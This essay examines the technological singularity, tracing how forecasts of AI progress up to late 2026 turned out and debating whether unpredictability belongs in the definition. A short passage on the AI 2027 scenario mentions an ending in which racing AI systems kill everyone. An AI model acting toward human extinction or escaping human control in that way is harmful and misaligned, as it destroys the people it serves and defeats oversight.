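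The whole list depends on an intelligence explosion or something close to it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that researchers remain divided about whether such an explosion is possible. Chan and colleagues accept that delays like the ones More described might keep even superhuman AI from speeding up technology much. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an explosion more likely than not this century, and argue that much of the preparation takes so few resources that it is worthwhile despite the uncertainty.

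A class can become more specific as evidence comes in. The 2025 paper warned generally about races for resources in space. In November 2026, a podcast in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026) discussed whether SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States about 99% of the world's space launch capacity, and whether the country could then lock its rivals out. Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, expects the United States to build the means to do so but not to use them.

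MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their list is incomplete and might leave out most of the technologies that will matter. They expect new ideas to be even harder to foresee than new machines, and some of those ideas might change how people think about every other item on the list. Someone in 1925 could have predicted more destructive weapons, as H. G. Wells had done in a 1914 novel about atomic bombs, but hardly anyone could have predicted the theory of computation, without which no one could have listed the risks of AI.

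Such dangers shouldn't be ignored just because nobody can describe them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) answers a critic who asked how anyone can define something that, by assumption, people can't yet conceive of. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. A medieval doctor could correctly predict that plague would return without knowing what a bacterium was, and could recommend keeping infected ships out of the harbour, which works whether or not anyone knows the cause. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend some similar preparations, such as helping governments to make good decisions quickly, because these would be useful against a problem nobody has foreseen.

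## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Nobody can yet score the forecasts that Bostrom, Hanson, and MacAskill and Moorhouse made, because they concern the world after a singularity. But people have been forecasting the approach to one since the 1950s, and many of those forecasts can now be checked. Their accuracy can't show whether anyone could foresee the aftermath. Methods that work on the approach might fail once superintelligence arrives. And even if forecasts of the approach were bad, the aftermath might still be predictable, since growth that has reached a ceiling can be easier to predict than growth still under way. The record does test the more general idea that people can foresee broad trends even when they can't foresee specifics.

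### Dates for human-level AI

In 1993 Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, so his range has four years left. He relied mainly on trends in computer hardware. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants thought that computers would match the raw power of a human brain in ten to forty years (2002 to 2032). A minority thought that the computers of the day might be as much as ten billion times too weak to do so. Vinge wrote that if the minority was right, hardware progress would start to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the design of better machines. Computers kept improving, so his forecast passed an early test. But the forecast was hard to get wrong, because its range covers 25 years and he attached no probability to it.

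Other people's dates varied widely. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied a database of 257 AI predictions, the earliest from the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, usually the middle of a range or the year to which the predictor gave a 50% chance. He and Sotala then compared the 62 predictions by experts with the 33 by journalists, writers and amateurs.

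Experts' predictions of when human-level AI would arrive often differed by fifty years, so many of them had to be badly wrong whatever the true date. About a third of the experts (21 of 62) predicted it would arrive 16 to 25 years after the time of writing, as did 13 of the 33 non-experts. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they showed much the same pattern. The experts seemed to know no more than anyone else. The predictions didn't support the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths, since only 12 of 55 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

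Armstrong and Sotala mostly had to compare predictions with each other because human-level AI hadn't arrived. They also lost information by reducing every prediction to one year. Armstrong's rule would turn Vinge's range into a prediction of 2017, which was too early, although the range may still prove right. An expert who wrote in 2012 that AI was 16 to 25 years away was predicting 2028 to 2037, which no longer seems unreasonable. But people had been saying for decades that AI was about that far away, so this is weak evidence of foresight.

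Experts do best at repetitive tasks where they soon learn whether they were right, and predicting human-level AI offers neither repetition nor quick feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished grind, meaning a lot of steady work, from insight. Managers can estimate reasonably well how long a video game will take to make. Estimating when someone would settle the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are spaced, seemed far harder, and Armstrong and Sotala guessed from its age that a proof probably wasn't close.

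Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof on November 20, 2026. According to Hutchison's *AI, Cryptography and the Urgent Race to Rekey* (2026), Alpöge built it with the company's model Claude over about 41 days, and the computer-checkable version is 17 million lines long. If machines can produce insights by working on a problem for a few weeks, the dates of discoveries may become more predictable, like the release dates of video games, but forecasters would first need to know how fast the machines were improving.

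### Eighteen months of forecasts

Forecasters now get more feedback, because many of them predict test scores and revenues that are known within a year or two. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of such forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that the general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were generally slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen.

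FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of programming problems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks the model can complete with a given success rate (here 80%), measured by how long they take people. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems in mathematics.

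| Measure | Whose forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI assistance | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
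| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem like the Millennium problems | AI researchers (median of over 1,000) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more bullish than most on the first two measures and still much too low.

The AI researchers' forecast was the furthest off. In December 2024 their median answer put the event about thirty years away. It happened 21 months later, when OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in about 88 hours. Todd himself had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

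Forecasters did badly even when the event was only months away. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in summer 2026 top forecasters, both human and AI, gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Events with a 5% chance do happen, but Alexander calls the field "a forecasting anomaly" and says that forecasters have underestimated AI every year.

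All six forecasts in the table were too slow. If the questions were unrelated and each forecast was equally likely to be too fast or too slow, the chance of this would be 1 in 64. The chance is higher when the questions are closely related, as these are. A model that gets better at mathematics will usually get better at programming too, and more people will pay for it. The six misses may therefore reflect one large surprise, and if progress had been slow over those eighteen months, the same forecasts could have been much too fast.

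Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would stay fast, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. He also hadn't fully appreciated how steady progress looks on a logarithmic scale, where going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. If a score starts at 2% and doubles every six months, it will reach 64% after two and a half years. Someone who saw the first two-point gain and expected the same gain every six months would have forecast 12%.

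Some broad forecasts did hold. Todd expected the main ways of improving AI to keep working through 2028, and so far they have. He and most other forecasters, including people who were badly wrong about what AI could do, also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

### A smooth trend that changed speed

Forecasters often rely on trends whose causes they only partly understand. Armstrong and Sotala suggested testing such a trend by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would still have held. A trend that passes this test can still speed up or slow down. Moore's law did well because it seemed to need little more than a market economy and no major catastrophes. Hanson's growth modes did badly because they conflicted with many plausible assumptions about how technology and societies develop.

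A language model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text that it hasn't seen. If the model gave a probability p to the word that actually came next, the loss for that word is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. Averaging over many words gives the loss for the model. (Models really predict pieces of words, but the calculation is the same.)

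In November 2026 OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Someone who had extended the earlier trend would have correctly predicted that loss would keep falling, but greatly underestimated how far.

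Whether the fast rate of progress continues depends on its cause. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw thinks OpenAI was probably catching up. The company had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research in a few months. If so, progress should slow once that research has been used up. If AI has instead started to speed up its own development, the fast rate might last or even rise. gw treats the first explanation as the default but doesn't claim to know that it is right.

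Loss is also an incomplete measure of AI capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that people can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it doesn't depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broad indexes of AI capability did not break trend when the loss did. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer outputs. People still disagree about whether AI progress sped up sevenfold in 2026 or hardly at all, even though they have the data.

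One of those indexes, from the research group Epoch AI, had sped up before. Epoch AI found that the best score on it grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before, starting around the time companies began to build "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress was two to three times as fast among reasoning models as among others.

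The apparent pace of progress also depends on whether the trend is drawn for one company or for the whole industry. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's models roughly doubled their rate of improvement in 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. The industry's best score came first from OpenAI and then from Anthropic, so the two doublings didn't add up to a fourfold speedup for the industry. On this reading, people who took the late-2025 speedup as a sign that AI was accelerating its own development may have been watching Anthropic do what OpenAI had done a year earlier.

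### How many theorems, and which

Mathematics has the clearest recent example of a total that nobody predicted from past trends. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the average was less than one a year and the most in any year was four.

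In principle, someone could forecast how many problems a model will solve without knowing which ones. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave one model about 4,000 open problems and in October 2026 published results on 372 of them, or 9.3%. If each problem had an independent 9.3% chance, luck on individual problems would mostly average out, and the total would have a 95% chance of falling between about 335 and 410. But averaging doesn't correct a mistaken rate, so a forecaster would have needed to know the 9.3% beforehand. OpenAI's earlier announcement had given a success rate of 45%, which would have implied about 1,800 results.

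Some of the answers surprised experts on the problems. *The Mathocalypse*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), describes one from the October release. In 2007, he and Greg Kuperberg asked whether, for every operation on quantum bits, some list of yes-or-no answers would let a quantum computer carry out the operation quickly. Most researchers working on the question expected the answer to be no, but OpenAI's model proved that it is yes. Someone could therefore have correctly predicted that AI would settle the question and still have been wrong about the answer.

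Another result in the release was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can find approximate solutions to hard problems. Many researchers had doubted the conjecture, though not Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it for most of her career. A third result confirmed something that nobody had seriously doubted.

Even the order of discoveries was unexpected. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that certain zeros of a mathematical function all lie on a single line. The October release included a proof that they all lie within a fixed distance of that line. Leech and colleagues report that the mathematician Frank Calegari called this a result that "no one ever imagined" getting without the full hypothesis. A proof of the full hypothesis followed about six weeks later.

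### Forecasting the forecasters

One trend forecast that seems to have been right was about when AI would overtake the best human forecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, recalls that people who extrapolate trends had long expected this to happen in 2026 or 2027. By November 2026, he thought AI had matched or passed the best humans. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found professional forecasters still ahead, but by only 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from luck. Their lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

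Nobody seems to have pictured the form it took. Alexander met a startup founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months.

About a year before Alexander's November post, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, than on ordinary ones. A president considering an AI treaty needs an answer to a conditional question. Researchers at the institute now test AI systems on a version of the strategy game *Civilization*, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. They can't do this with real history, so a good record on ordinary questions is only limited evidence of how reliable AI systems are on the forecasts that matter most for policy.

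### *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, including Alexander, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario for the next few years. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, they argued that AI would soon reach human level and then rapidly improve itself, with an extreme acceleration of science and economic growth.

"AI 2027" dates many of its events to the month but leaves open whether humans survive. In one ending, the race to build AI continues and the machines kill everyone. In the other, developers slow down and a small group of people keeps control. The scenario also states that its forecasts become substantially more uncertain after 2026, partly because those years were further away and partly because the effects of AI would begin to compound in 2027.

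Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts he reviewed. At 80% of the pace, a development forecast for two years after publication would take two and a half. Revenue, however, has grown faster than forecast. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

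The scenario was also meant to describe the course of events its authors thought most likely, which can come well before their median date. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in each year after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the total doesn't pass 50% until 2030. The authors should therefore have expected progress to fall somewhat behind the scenario, roughly as it has. Their good score so far covers only the years they were most confident about.

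In all of these cases, forecasters were mostly right about the direction. They expected AI to get better at mathematics and programming, loss to keep falling, and companies to earn more. They were much worse at predicting speed, even though speed is as broad a feature of the future as direction. The forecast "AI will solve a famous open problem by 2054" is about as coarse as a dated forecast can be, since it doesn't specify the problem, the company or the method. It came true less than two years after 2024, but a government that had used it for planning that year would have expected to have about thirty years to prepare.

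## Whether unpredictability belongs in the definition

Suppose that ten years before the singularity, a forecaster publishes a correct description of the world that follows it. Some definitions require a singularity to be unpredictable, so under those definitions the event she predicted would not be a singularity.

Bostrom raised this problem in the 1998 exchange. He thought people used the word for at least three different things:

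- Verticality: technology starts to develop extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: someone creates a mind that far surpasses human minds.
- Unpredictability: there is a point beyond which nobody can predict anything, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Vinge seemed to believe that technology would take off, that superintelligence would arrive, and that people couldn't predict the aftermath, but Bostrom couldn't tell whether all three were part of Vinge's definition of the singularity. If the first two happened and people could predict the aftermath, then depending on the definition, either there would have been no singularity, or there would have been one and Vinge would have been wrong to call it unpredictable. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but he wanted an answer so that people would stop talking past one another.

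Astronomers once had a similar choice about comets. For most of history nobody could predict when one would appear. In 1705 Edmond Halley calculated that the comet of 1682 would return around 1758, and it did. Astronomers kept calling it a comet and accepted that some comets are predictable.

There are also other ways for some of Bostrom's three claims to hold without the rest. He considered a world without superintelligence but with nanotechnology, meaning machines that can build almost anything molecule by molecule. He expected very fast progress there but no singularity, because people would still need years to design all the new products. Vinge agreed that this world would have no singularity. He called verticality "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence, so he didn't think it was essential either. In summing up his position, he replaced unpredictability in Bostrom's strong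 sense with the narrower claim that progress would become harder to understand.

### Chislenko's concept horizon

Alexander Chislenko proposed replacing "singularity" with "concept horizon" because a horizon is relative to an observer, has many possible points of entry, and has an "ever-elusive position".

A sailor whose eyes are 2 metres above the water sees the horizon about 5 kilometres away, and from the top of a 50-metre mast she would see it about 25 kilometres away. The water is the same at both distances, and the horizon moves away as she sails towards it. Forecasters' horizons would similarly differ from person to person and move as they learned more. Chislenko thought most people were already past theirs, since they had no useful model of where civilisation was going and would find a future full of smarter machines "about equally confusing". He expected large research groups to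 see further than individuals.

The SF Encyclopedia reports a related suggestion that some version of the singularity may already have happened, since earlier cultures could not have predicted our world of phones and constant information. That is reasonable if a singularity is any future an observer could not predict, but then nearly every century contains a singularity for some earlier observer.

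Chislenko described a prediction as an observer's estimate of particular quantities a certain time ahead. The formula for the prediction horizon of an unstable system fits this description well, because the horizon depends on the observer's measurements and on how large an error she can accept, as well as on the system. Unpredictability is still partly a property of the system, since a more unstable system is harder for everyone to predict.

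So unpredictability is a relation between an event, a person and a question, and calling the singularity "unpredictable" leaves out the person and the question. Vinge said that the aftermath was unknowable to anyone living before it, which specifies the person but not the question. How predictable the aftermath is can be very different for different questions, such as "Will anything travel faster than light?" and "What will people do for a living?"

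The choice of question can also make an explosion seem closer than it is. Chislenko noticed that people pay most attention to whichever quantity is about to peak. They watched population, then energy use, then expansion into space, then computer memory and speed. Each time, all of history seemed to lead up to an explosion in that quantity, and people forgot they had recently been just as excited about another.

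### Definitions with and without it

Wood's definition explicitly includes unpredictability, with outcomes that are "practically impossible to foresee". In the milder wording usual in encyclopedias, technological growth accelerates beyond human control and changes civilisation in unpredictable ways. TechSpot (2026), a technology news site, describes AI becoming smarter than people and causing changes "so rapid we can't predict or control them".

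The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished three senses of "singularity". In the loose sense, ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. In the core sense, which he adopted, there is an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, whether or not anything becomes infinite or anyone can foresee the result. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he again defined the singularity as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one.

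These definitions disagree about quite ordinary cases:

| What happens | Wood | Loose sense | Chalmers's core sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs design smarter AIs for five years, and nobody could have foreseen the outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but forecasters reliably foresaw the outcome | No | No | Yes |
| The same as the first case, but it takes thirty years | No | Yes | Yes |
| People build a superintelligence that speeds up technology unforeseeably but never designs a better AI | Yes | Yes | No |
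| The internet spreads, with consequences nobody foresaw | No | Yes | No |

Including unpredictability lets Wood distinguish the singularity from disruptions that could have been predicted from a good trend line, such as the spread of digital photography. It also keeps his definition close to what Vinge originally meant. But it makes "the singularity is unpredictable" true by definition, like "bachelors are unmarried", so the statement gives no reason to think that the arrival of superintelligence would be unpredictable. People who have learned the definition can easily mistake it for a discovery. A historian would also have to examine what forecasters could have known, as well as what happened, to find out whether a singularity had occurred.

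Chalmers leaves unpredictability out of his definition, so he can argue for the singularity step by step. He claims that there will be AI of at least human level, that it will lead to AI smarter than any human, and that this will lead to AI as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the steps. In his reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers counted about seven thorough sceptics, of whom only three engaged with the steps in detail. Even so, debating these steps is better than debating whether the future is knowable in general.

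Chalmers's definition is narrower than Vinge's. A computer network that became intelligent, or a person with an enhanced brain, could transform the world without designing a successor. Vinge would have called that a singularity, but it falls outside Chalmers's definition. Chalmers remarks that even Vinge's fiction contains less of this repeated self-improvement than one might expect. His definition also doesn't require any effect on ordinary people, which is what most readers care about.

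The best compromise is probably to define the singularity by its cause and its effect on human affairs, and to treat unpredictability as a claim about it. That way, people can reject the claim without having to say that they don't believe in the singularity, and those who accept the claim can still argue for it.

### Forecasting what nobody can foresee

Hanson objected that Vinge couldn't really believe his own strong claim, since Vinge admitted that he liked to think about what things would be like afterwards. Others who call the aftermath unknowable tend to say that it will be dangerous, that change will be extremely fast, or that the human era will end. If they know any of this, the strong claim is false.

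They could reply that they are forecasting only the approach to the singularity, not the aftermath. That covers unemployment in the last years before superintelligence, but not the end of the human era. They could also list exceptions, as Bostrom's wording does for physics. It is consistent to say that nobody can know anything about the aftermath except that humans won't be in charge. But who holds power is one of the main things people want to know, and a claim with many exceptions like that is only the mild claim.

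Vinge replied to the commentators that he was offering scenarios, which naturally contradicted one another, and that playing with them could suggest symptoms to watch for and safer strategies. A person can describe several possible futures without claiming to know which will happen. However, in a message that Hanson quoted on the Extropians list, Vinge wrote that he regarded some of his scenarios as more likely than others. By Nielsen's test, someone who can justify unequal probabilities is making a prediction. Vinge seemed aware of the difficulty, because he added that he usually speculated "after acknowledging that I shouldn't have any business doing so", an acknowledgement that the mild claim doesn't require.

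### Steering towards a better outcome

Bostrom's argument about steering is more serious because it concerns what people should do. If nobody can know how present actions will affect the aftermath, someone who believes the strong claim has no reason to try to make the singularity go well.

Suppose a government could raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51% by spending a billion dollars on making AI systems safer. That would be well worth the money. But someone who believes the strong claim can't say whether the spending would raise the chance, lower it or leave it unchanged. She could still care about its effects on the years before the singularity, but she couldn't say how it would affect the rest of the future.

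This shows that hardly anyone acts as though the strong claim were true, but it doesn't refute the claim, which could be both true and paralysing. Wood, for instance, writes on Transpolitica that people have "no time to lose" in managing the technologies that could lead to superintelligence, and that it will probably be too late once superintelligence has emerged. Starting early helps only if someone can tell which early actions are good, so his advice seems to rely on knowing more about the outcome than his definition allows.

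Ignorance might still be a reason to avoid or delay the singularity, just as a hiker on a mountain stops walking in thick fog. But the hiker stops because she knows that mountains have cliffs and that fog usually lifts. If the strong claim is true, people wouldn't know whether disaster was any more likely than a good outcome, and waiting wouldn't help them find out, because the aftermath would stay unknowable until it arrived.

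Without probabilities, a cautious person could try choosing the option with the least terrible worst case. The worst case after a singularity is human extinction. But David Brin thought in 1998 that the means of mass destruction were spreading so quickly to small groups that without a rapid growth in wisdom "we're all doomed", and Vinge also found self-destruction plausible. If extinction is the worst case with or without a singularity, the rule doesn't favour either option. People then need at least a rough idea of which is more dangerous, and they can't have one if the strong claim is true.

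The mild claim supports caution much better. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a version of this argument on a podcast released on December 6, 2026. He said governments would need to limit how much smarter than people AI models may become, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". He added that things people can't understand may be harder for them to control. The argument assumes that foresight comes in degrees and that a policy can preserve some of it. Altman also said the limit needn't last forever, because he thinks people will get smarter, which would move the horizon in the way Chislenko described.

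### "It is the Will of God"

Anders Sandberg complained that many discussions end with the statement that nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity. He said this stops all further inquiry, just as believers do when they say "It is the Will of God", and he thought it also made people feel helpless. The Australian writer Damien Broderick quoted the complaint in his own contribution to the 1998 exchange.

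Sandberg was mainly criticising the "Transcension", in which people become something completely different and unknowable. He called it the most dangerous version of the singularity because it is the most overwhelming, and he listed the prediction horizon as a separate version.

Hanson made the same complaint to Vinge. He wrote that the word "unknowable" had become "a mental block" for a great many smart people who think about the future, and that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked others for even attempting an analysis. He asked Vinge to rebuke these fans. Vinge didn't, but replied that he liked to speculate about superhumans himself.

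Hanson was reporting his own experience, and nobody seems to have counted how often such conversations stop. Some evidence suggests that including unpredictability in the definition doesn't generally stop discussion. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that academic philosophers and scientists had mostly ignored the singularity, but he suggested that its "highly speculative flavor" had put them off, which is a different explanation. Wood wrote a book about the singularity with unpredictability in his definition.

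Vinge's scenarios are the best evidence that someone can accept the claim of unpredictability and keep inquiring. In his reply to Max More, he imagined writing an essay in 2050 to explain why superhuman machines had never arrived. His explanation would be "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", an invented principle that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each thousandfold improvement in hardware would then add only a fixed amount to what software could do, and every attempt at a very large system would end in disaster.

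Vinge then suggested that people in 1998 watch how programmers designed large systems. If they kept using deterministic methods, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to non-deterministic, biological approaches, he would bet on the singularity, and in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in animal terms. This was one of his better guesses, since neural networks came to dominate AI research from about 2012.

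That scenario stops short of the singularity, but he wrote others that don't. In an essay for a British science-fiction convention in 1996, he described a network of billions of reasoning machines that merge and split as their work requires. When they compete, the losers contribute to the next solution instead of dying. He attached the essay to his replies and called it one "possible flavor of unknowability", adding "[sic :-]".

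Chalmers argued, more practically, that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it. Their thinking might not improve the outcome, but nobody can make a reasoned judgment about that without first doing much of the thinking. The same applies to unpredictability, because people can find out how much they can foresee only by trying.

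### Why the description lasted

In 1998 Vinge still supported the strong claim, but only as an intuition. Yet people still describe the singularity as the point past which nobody can predict what will happen. This has several possible explanations, some better supported than others.

The description of the singularity as unpredictable came out of fiction writing. Vinge himself told the story of Campbell's rejection letter, and his 1983 article pointed to the troubles of science-fiction writers. Fiction may also have helped the description last, because an author who treats the future as unknowable doesn't have to invent it. But this second point is a guess about authors' motives, and it doesn't explain why people who never read science fiction repeat the description.

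There is some indirect evidence that the vivid metaphor has helped the word "singularity" survive. None of the many proposed alternatives replaced it, including Broderick's "the Spike", More's "Surge", Chislenko's "concept horizon" and "the transcendence", which Vinge liked despite worrying about its religious associations. More recently, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has preferred "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). The names that failed to replace "singularity" were mostly more accurate and less dramatic, although "the Spike" is also dramatic. It is less clear whether the metaphor has also helped the claim of unpredictability survive, because people now often use the image without the claim. For example, Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took Altman's "event horizon" to be the point at which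 AI begins to improve itself.

Another explanation is that the description suits both believers and critics. Believers can imagine anything they like after the singularity without having to defend the details, while critics can point out that an unknowable power sounds a lot like God. More wrote in 1998 that the singularity combined technological excitement with "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes", and a character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division*, from the same year, calls it "the Rapture for nerds". Vinge himself suspected that he had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met "some kind of inner needs".

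His admission is evidence about one person, and the rest is conjecture. Another difficulty is that believers in the religious version usually expect something definite, such as immortality. Vinge noticed that Yudkowsky's contribution to the exchange presented the singularity as both good and almost inevitable, and warned that this combination had driven many successful ideologies, whether or not they were true. Someone who is sure that the singularity will be good isn't relying on its being unpredictable. Even if the religious comparison explains why people like an idea, it doesn't show that the idea is false.

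It is easy to document that reference works and the press repeat the phrase, but harder to show that repetition made it last, because reference works also repeat phrases that have lasted for other reasons. The encyclopedia wording includes unpredictable changes, the SF Encyclopedia has technology accelerating "into unpredictable regions", and journalists who need a definition quickly will find one of these. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, even attributes the idea to the wrong person. The article says that in Kurzweil's version technological progress "becomes impossible to predict", a few paragraphs after reporting his forecast that people and computers will merge around 2045. Reference works aren't unanimous, either. LessWrong gives the event horizon as one of three meanings and says the site mostly uses another, the intelligence explosion.

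Finally, the description may have lasted because it is partly right. Most people find the world after superintelligence harder to picture than the world after the next election, and "nobody can see past it" is a shorter way to say so than the mild claim.

### How people use the word now

Altman opened his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* by writing that "we are past the event horizon", then made dated forecasts. He expected 2026 to bring systems that could "figure out novel insights", and he was right, since AI systems contributed core insights to work on long-standing mathematical problems that year. He thought 2027 might bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. For the 2030s he predicted abundant intelligence and energy, but also that people would still love their families and swim in lakes.

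Altman wrote that nobody knew how far intelligence could go beyond the human level, and that it was hard even to imagine what people would have discovered by 2035. These are uncertainties about specifics, though, and he was confident about the broad character of the change. Near the end he wrote that "most of the path in front of us is now lit", which is close to the opposite of Vinge's stone wall.

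He explained the sense of a wall as an effect of where people stand. Exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", he wrote, but is really one smooth curve. The mathematics supports him. If something doubles every year, then in any year it is 32 times as large as it was five years earlier and will be 32 times larger again five years later. The curve looks equally steep ahead from every point on it, so it has no special date. On this account verticality depends on the observer, just as Chislenko thought the horizon did. (Ord's growth curves with r above 1 are different, because they do have a special date.)

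Altman's remarks show how hard it is to date a singularity like that. In January 2025 he posted that he was "near the singularity; unclear which side". Five months later he said humanity was past the event horizon. In July 2026 he said "we are now, like, in the singularity", but in December he said humanity was "on the eve" of it.

Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that the founders of the payments company Stripe told investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on January 1. As evidence, they said that new sign-ups to Stripe had risen 50% in a year and that the number of companies founded through its incorporation service had more than doubled. Kahn describes the singularity as the point when AI drives change faster than people can keep up with. This defines the singularity by the pace of change and does not rule out forecasting what the change will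 bring.

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun. He published the speech in issue 477 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (2026), under the title "Inside the Event Horizon". He quoted Vinge's line about the point where "our models must be discarded", then forecast that science as a whole would speed up over the coming years and asked the economists and officials listening to prepare. The economists would need to keep at least some of their models to follow that advice.

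The sceptics don't use unpredictability as their test either. Brian Jackson, a research director whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, denied that the singularity had arrived because AI systems weren't yet setting their own goals or sustaining themselves. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, doubts that our descendants will ever call a single moment the singularity, and is sure that it won't come this decade. He prefers the wording of Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who said only that humanity was in the "foothills".
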